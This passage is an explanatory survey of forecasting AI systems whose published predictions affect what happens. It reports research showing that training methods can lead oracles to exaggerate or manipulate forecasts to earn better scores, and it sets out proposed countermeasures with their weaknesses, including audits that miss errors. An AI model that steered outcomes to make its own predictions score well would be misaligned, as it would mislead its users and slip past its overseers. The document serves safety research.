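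Another method tries different versions of the model in different towns and keeps the one with the best record. Since printing 100% gets a better quadratic score than printing 90%, the developer keeps the version that exaggerates, without meaning to reward influence. Reinforcement learning has the same effect if the reward for each published forecast depends on what happens next. Bengio and colleagues warn that merely choosing among saved versions of a model by their errors after deployment would create pressure to influence the world.

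Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this difference with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round. A learner could therefore make the next round easier by accepting about 0.25 more squared error in the current one.

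Learners that only adjusted their predictions towards the outcomes did not exploit this. The researchers then changed the training method but kept the same measure of performance. They trained groups of learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. In large groups, the learners often began making the bad prediction that improved their later scores.

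A second test found a similar problem without any copying. The learner chose in each round whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depended on its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but lowers the next round's reward by a whole point. The learner was set to count only the current round, so it should have defected every time. Yet with *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the reward each action brings, it cooperated in about 80–90% of rounds in three of five runs, as if future rewards counted too. Because the learner rarely changed its move, it usually cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. Cooperation therefore went with a higher reward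 in the same round but did not cause it, like taking only Box B in Newcomb's problem.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommendations changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. Copying the best recommenders made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers more. The researchers built the simulated readers to change in response to recommendations, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real readers change. These results show that a developer can introduce an incentive to influence outcomes by changing the training method alone. They are old results from tiny learners, though, and don't show how often a large forecasting model would behave this way.

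Armstrong thinks an AI that has always made ordinary stock-market forecasts might learn manipulation gradually. It is unlikely to hit suddenly on a highly manipulative forecast, but even ordinary forecasts change people's behaviour a little, so it could learn which ones best confirm themselves and move towards more manipulative ones. A reader objected that a simple predictor could not learn this, because its past training data would contain no such cases. The objection is good if developers train the model once on old records, but not if they keep training it on the results of its own published forecasts.

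Developers have a practical reason to train forecasting models on recent outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a question is of little use for training if the model already knows the answer, which rules out most past events. The paper recommends collecting far more questions from markets, public statistics and the news, and lists self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges that better forecasters would bring. If people come to rely on AI forecasts, earlier forecasts will have helped produce more of those recent outcomes.

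## Designs that remove the incentive or the choice

An oracle can choose a harmful forecast only if it has some freedom in what it reports. Some proposed designs remove its incentive to influence events, while others fix in advance which of several accurate answers it must give. So far, both kinds exist only as theoretical proposals or in toy experiments.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

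Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which can earn a nonzero score only when its answer stays hidden. After the oracle answers, a random device determines whether the operators read the answer. Usually they do, but only after ending the session with a score of zero. Occasionally the device triggers an *erasure*, in which nobody ever sees the answer and an automatic system scores it against the outcome.

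The oracle gets a score only when its answer is erased unread, so it cannot improve its score by manipulating readers. Under a proper scoring rule, it does best to report the probability of the event given that the answer is erased, and its report cannot affect that probability. McCarthy's condition that the forecaster cannot influence the event therefore holds whenever the oracle is scored.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If investors read it, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not. For a company that would earn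 6 if nobody read the prediction, the trained network predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if that prediction is published. An accurate published prediction would be 10.5.

Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, one where nobody reads the forecast. A founder who asks for a forecast knows that she will read it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) offers a basis for a reply. It points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A town that asks where its flood defences will fail wants to know what would happen if it did nothing, so that it can make repairs. There may be no self-consistent forecast for the town, because a warning prompts repairs that make it false, and reassurance prevents the repairs that would make it true. This reply works for warnings, but it doesn't help a founder who needs to know how much money her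 investors will actually provide before she decides how many people to hire.

The design also has practical limits. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback on only one question in a hundred. A forecast of whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure. Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict what happens once people have read the second one's answer. An erasure also has to look like ordinary silence, because if a newspaper prints a forecast every morning, a blank space might itself start a bank run.

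*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a system that plans as if it were in an imaginary world where erasures happen, so no real erasures are needed. Users get every answer, but the forecasts depend on how well the system models that imaginary world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. That prevents long, persuasive messages, but a single "yes" could still start a bank run. They recommend this design for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

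### Fitting the report without steering the outcome

Machine-learning systems usually improve by following a *gradient*, which shows how the score would change if the system adjusted its report slightly. When the report influences the outcome, the gradient includes both the change in how well the report fits a given outcome and the effect of changing the outcome itself. Treutlein and Hudson study oracles with a *stop-gradient*, which leaves out the second effect. Such an oracle may be able to predict that a different report would lead to a different outcome, but its updates treat the outcome as fixed.

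Under the quadratic score, the full gradient is

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1).

A stop-gradient keeps only the first term, which is zero only when f(p) = p. The oracle can therefore settle only at a self-consistent forecast, or at 0% or 100% if the gradient pushes it there. At the bank's 90% forecast, the first term is zero but the second is 0.64 × 0.8, or about 0.51. An oracle that followed the full gradient would therefore exaggerate by forecasting more than 90%, while one with a stop-gradient would stay at 90%.

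Small adjustments can also succeed where full corrections fail. In the poll with a strong underdog effect, a pollster who printed each new result as the next forecast ended up alternating between 34% and 74%. A pollster who moves only a fifth of the way towards each result prints 54%, 52.8%, 52.2% and 51.9%, halving the distance to the correct 51.6% each time. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if an oracle starts close enough to a self-consistent forecast where the slope of the reaction function is below 1, small enough steps will lead it there.

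When there are several such forecasts, the starting point determines which one the oracle settles on, as it did for the newspaper that kept revising its forecast of a bank run. If the oracle settles on 90%, its lack of intent to cause a run doesn't help the depositors.

Treutlein and Hudson accept that the result depends on such accidents. They still prefer this design to an oracle that optimizes its choice for some purpose of its own, partly because honest reports give people better information for their decisions. Users could also ask only questions that have a single, safe self-consistent answer, though they would need to know a lot about the reaction function to recognise such questions. Treutlein and Hudson think an oracle would be safest if it predicted only things it cannot influence.

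A stop-gradient also removes the incentive to influence outcomes only within the calculation that contains it. If the developer tries several training methods and keeps the one with the best total score, the incentive can return, as it did when Krueger and colleagues copied their best-scoring learners.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Some forecasts affect events only because somebody uses them to make a decision. The forecaster can then give a separate forecast for each option, such as one for the Covid outbreak with social distancing and one without. But the forecaster could use these forecasts to influence which option the decision-maker picks.

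*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit where a certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. The hospital asks for a forecast for each kind of care and chooses the one with the lower forecast risk of death. It scores only the forecast for the care it gives, because it never finds out what would have happened with the other.

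| Forecast with ordinary care | Forecast with extra care | Care the hospital gives | Chance of death | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Extra | 20% | −0.16 |
| 90% | 95% | Ordinary | 90% | −0.09 |

The lie in the second row earns more because a patient with a 90% chance of dying is more predictable than one with a 20% chance, and because nobody ever tests the false forecast. In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this problem affects every scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

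Hudson describes two earlier remedies. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts by choosing at random, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. The hospital would then sometimes have to deny extra care to patients who need it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed letting the forecaster choose the option and paying it in proportion to the benefit, but the decision-maker must then put a value on every outcome.

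Hudson's own solution uses at least two forecasters and pays each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose forecasters A and B report probabilities a and b for the option that the hospital chooses, and the true chance is c. Under the quadratic score, A's expected payment is

(b − c)² − (a − c)².

The penalty for unpredictability, c(1 − c), is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels out and neither gains by making the outcome more certain.

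If A and B both tell the lie in the table, each expects a payment of zero. If A instead honestly reports a 20% risk with extra care, and the hospital goes by the most favourable forecast it has received for each option, the hospital gives extra care. A's forecast is then exactly right, and B's is 75 points too high. A expects to gain 0.56 and B to lose the same amount, so A has a reason to abandon the shared lie.

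Hudson's theorem concerns *equilibria*, where no forecaster can gain by changing its own reports alone. The payments always add up to zero, and in equilibrium each forecaster expects zero. If a false forecast made a poor option look best, a rival could profit by forecasting that option honestly, without changing the decision. If false forecasts made the best option look poor, a rival could profit by forecasting it honestly and getting it chosen. In equilibrium, the decision-maker therefore picks the option it would pick if all forecasts were honest, and the forecasts for that option are honest. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this result.

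Forecasters still have little reason to be accurate about options that nobody takes. The decision-maker can give them a reason by choosing at random among the acceptable options, without risking the terrible ones.

Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an invented world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision-maker usually took the action that looked best, and the training was designed to let the networks learn to influence that choice. Without competition, a network became very accurate about the actions it steered the decision-maker towards but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks that competed against a copy of themselves became more accurate about all the actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network also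 removed manipulation the network had already learned, faster than training that only stopped rewarding manipulation.

The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the same things. If A knows more than B about one treatment, A expects to win whenever the hospital chooses that treatment, so it has a reason to recommend it. Hudson replies that this matters less when both forecasters are versions of one model, and the slightly different versions in the experiment did not become dishonest.

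The options must also describe everything the forecast could influence. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. The forecaster could still lead her to order something cheap by predicting that she will dislike her lunch. A longer list of options can still be searched quickly, since repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other finds the best of 1,000 options in ten rounds. But the newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects thousands of depositors who each decide separately, so there is no single decision-maker whose options could be listed.

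### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Bengio and colleagues want to train a system that never develops preferences about the effects of its answers. Their design pairs a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, with a Scaffold, an inspectable program that queries the Predictor and selects which answers to release.

The Predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed collection of data. The data distinguish facts from claims. For instance, a statement by the Flat Earth Society is recorded as something the society said, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is to be true. This is meant to train the Predictor to explain people's goals without adopting them.

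Training is *consequence-invariant*, meaning the effects of a model's deployed predictions never influence which model the developer selects. Outcomes that follow a release can enter a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

The formal version of this condition uses symmetry. Suppose a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals the published forecast of that chance, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. As in Bob's leap, many different forecasts would prove accurate. A predictor could steer the counter to +5 by forecasting upward steps when it is below 5 and downward steps when it is above. But if up and down are otherwise interchangeable, a predictor that satisfies the condition cannot have this policy, because swapping up and down would turn it into one that steers towards −5. The predictor could still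 steer towards zero, which the swap leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

The Predictor treats a published answer as an *intervention*. If a well-informed forecaster publishes a 90% chance of a bank run, the forecast may reflect the bank's weakness. To isolate the effect of publishing it, the Predictor estimates what would happen if someone set the published number to 90% regardless of the bank's condition. It makes one such estimate for each possible number, and together these form its estimate of the reaction function. It doesn't have to choose among self-consistent forecasts, because it only predicts what would happen if each were published.

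The Scaffold makes that choice. It looks for a self-consistent answer, which for the bank is 10%, 60% or 90%. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose among these by explicit criteria that people can audit, which may include how closely each answer matches its own effects or which has the lowest predicted risk of harm. If the criterion is to avoid bank runs, the Scaffold prints 10%. If no answer is self-consistent, it can print the one with the smallest gap between the prediction and the result it would produce.

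The Scaffold also withholds an answer that would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 40% without a forecast, and publishing a forecast of 90% would raise it to 90%. The odds of a run would rise from 2:3 to 9:1, so a reasonable limit on the increase would block the forecast. This assumes that saying nothing is safe, and Bengio and colleagues note that cases where silence is risky need separate treatment.

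Their main theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous models among untrained models with similar error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. In an invented example, a share of one in a billion and a factor of a thousand would give a limit of one in a million. Nobody can yet calculate the real figures.

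The safety case therefore depends mainly on its assumptions:

- Dangerous models are rare at every level of error.
- Training does not accidentally make them much more common.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions so as to produce a harmful result.
- Even a perfect Predictor's released answers would not add up to an unacceptable risk.

Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors, so they expect dangerous models to be rare. To damage the mental health of many chatbot users, for example, a Predictor that screens the chatbot's replies would have to misjudge thousands of them in the same direction. The argument is weaker for a bank run, which a single bad forecast might start. The safety case also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

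A Predictor trained this way might not remain disinterested once its answers had real effects. In an online discussion of *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson doubts that incentives learned only from data that predictions cannot affect would carry over as desired. Bengio and colleagues suggest including small, deliberately created cases in which predictions did affect outcomes, so that the Predictor could learn what such effects look like without being rewarded for causing them. Nobody has yet shown that this is enough, and their paper sets out requirements for such a system, not a finished design.

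### Answering with a range

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule, when any of several single answers would come true if given. In the start-up example, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent, and the chance of success without a forecast is 40%.

The oracle would still have a choice if its set only had to include the chance of success after the founder has seen the set. "10%" alone would meet that requirement, and so would "90%" alone. "Anything from 0% to 100%" would also meet it, but would give the founder no information.

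Heitzig's stricter requirement allows for a reader who settles on part of the answer. If the founder hears "10% to 40%" and decides to believe 30%, the resulting chance must also lie between 10% and 40%. The same must hold for any other part she might settle on, and each value in the answer must be one that some reading of it would bring about. She might also disregard the answer, which amounts to getting no forecast, so every valid answer includes the 40% baseline.

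Adding values to a set never removes any of the results that its parts might produce. For any rule with this property, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest set that reproduces itself exactly, called the *least fixed point*, and Heitzig's oracle reports that set. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, the Knaster–Tarski theorem does not require a continuous reaction function, and it gives a single answer.

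For the start-up, the search for an answer starts at the baseline of 40%. Announcing 40% would make the chance of success 30.8%, and announcing 30.8% would make it 22.7%. Repeating this step gives 17.0%, then 13.6%, and the figures keep falling towards 10%. They never reach 80% or 90%, because 80% is unstable and the baseline is below it. If the answer has to be an unbroken range, it is 10% to 40%.

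Heitzig proves that the answer always runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached from it, under two conditions. The reaction function must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises. There must also be no *overshoot*, meaning that announcing a range never leads to a chance outside those its individual values would produce. A founder unsettled by ranges might break the second condition. In Heitzig's simulation of such a founder, the least fixed point was an unbroken range from 10% to about 26% plus scattered points up to 40%, which would be hard to explain.

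The bank's reaction function rises steadily between 10% and 40%, so the same reasoning applies if depositors do not overshoot. If the chance of a run without a forecast is 40%, the successive figures are 35.5%, 30.4%, 25.0% and so on, and the oracle reports the range 10% to 40%. If that chance were 10%, the oracle would report only 10%.

Suppose the bank's baseline is 55%. Repeated revision from 55% leads down to 10%, so Heitzig's rule gives a range of 10% to 55%. The nearest stable forecast is 90%, but using it instead would give a range of 55% to 90%. A reader who settled on 55% would then make the chance 53.8%, which is outside that range.

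### Who chooses the rule?

A fixed rule leaves the oracle no choice of forecast, but somebody still has to choose the rule. Heitzig also describes an "even-handed" version, which reports the smallest valid set that includes the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the start-up, that set is 10% to 90%. He calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision.

The table compares what different designs would print about the bank in a fairly calm town and in a nervous one. It assumes that the oracle with a stop-gradient starts at the baseline and that ranges cause no overshoot.

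| Design | 40% chance of a run without a forecast | 70% chance of a run without a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 40% | 70% |
| Stop-gradient | 10% | 90% |
| Scaffold told to avoid runs | 10% | 10% |
| Smallest range | 10% to 40% | 70% to 90% |
| Even-handed range | 10% to 90% | 10% to 90% |

In the nervous town, the smallest range confirms the depositors' fears, although a forecast of 10% would also have been accurate and would probably have saved the bank. Heitzig's rule is neutral in that it treats forecasts of "run" and "no run" alike, but it favours whichever outcome the town was already heading for. The Scaffold's rule favours the depositors because its designers decided bank runs are bad.

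These rules move the choice from the oracle to its designers. That is still an improvement, because people can read a written rule, argue about it and check that the oracle follows it. Having a set rule also prevents the oracle from switching rules between questions to get the results it prefers. But designers who call a rule neutral may overlook the outcomes it favours.

The Scaffold and Heitzig's rule also require estimates of how people would react to reports that nobody has published. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because outcomes can be observed only for the report the oracle makes. A developer could train a model on past forecasts and their outcomes to predict reactions to other forecasts, but this works only if people react to new forecasts much as they did to old ones. Bengio and colleagues similarly assume that the same causal laws govern past and future events.

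Near an unstable forecast, small errors in these estimates can greatly change the reported range. Suppose the chance of a run is 58% without a forecast, and the smallest range under the bank's true reaction function is 10% to 58%. If the oracle's estimate of that function were one percentage point too high throughout, the successive figures would rise instead of falling, and the oracle would report a range of 58% to about 92%. An auditor who checked only whether the oracle had followed its rule would find nothing wrong.
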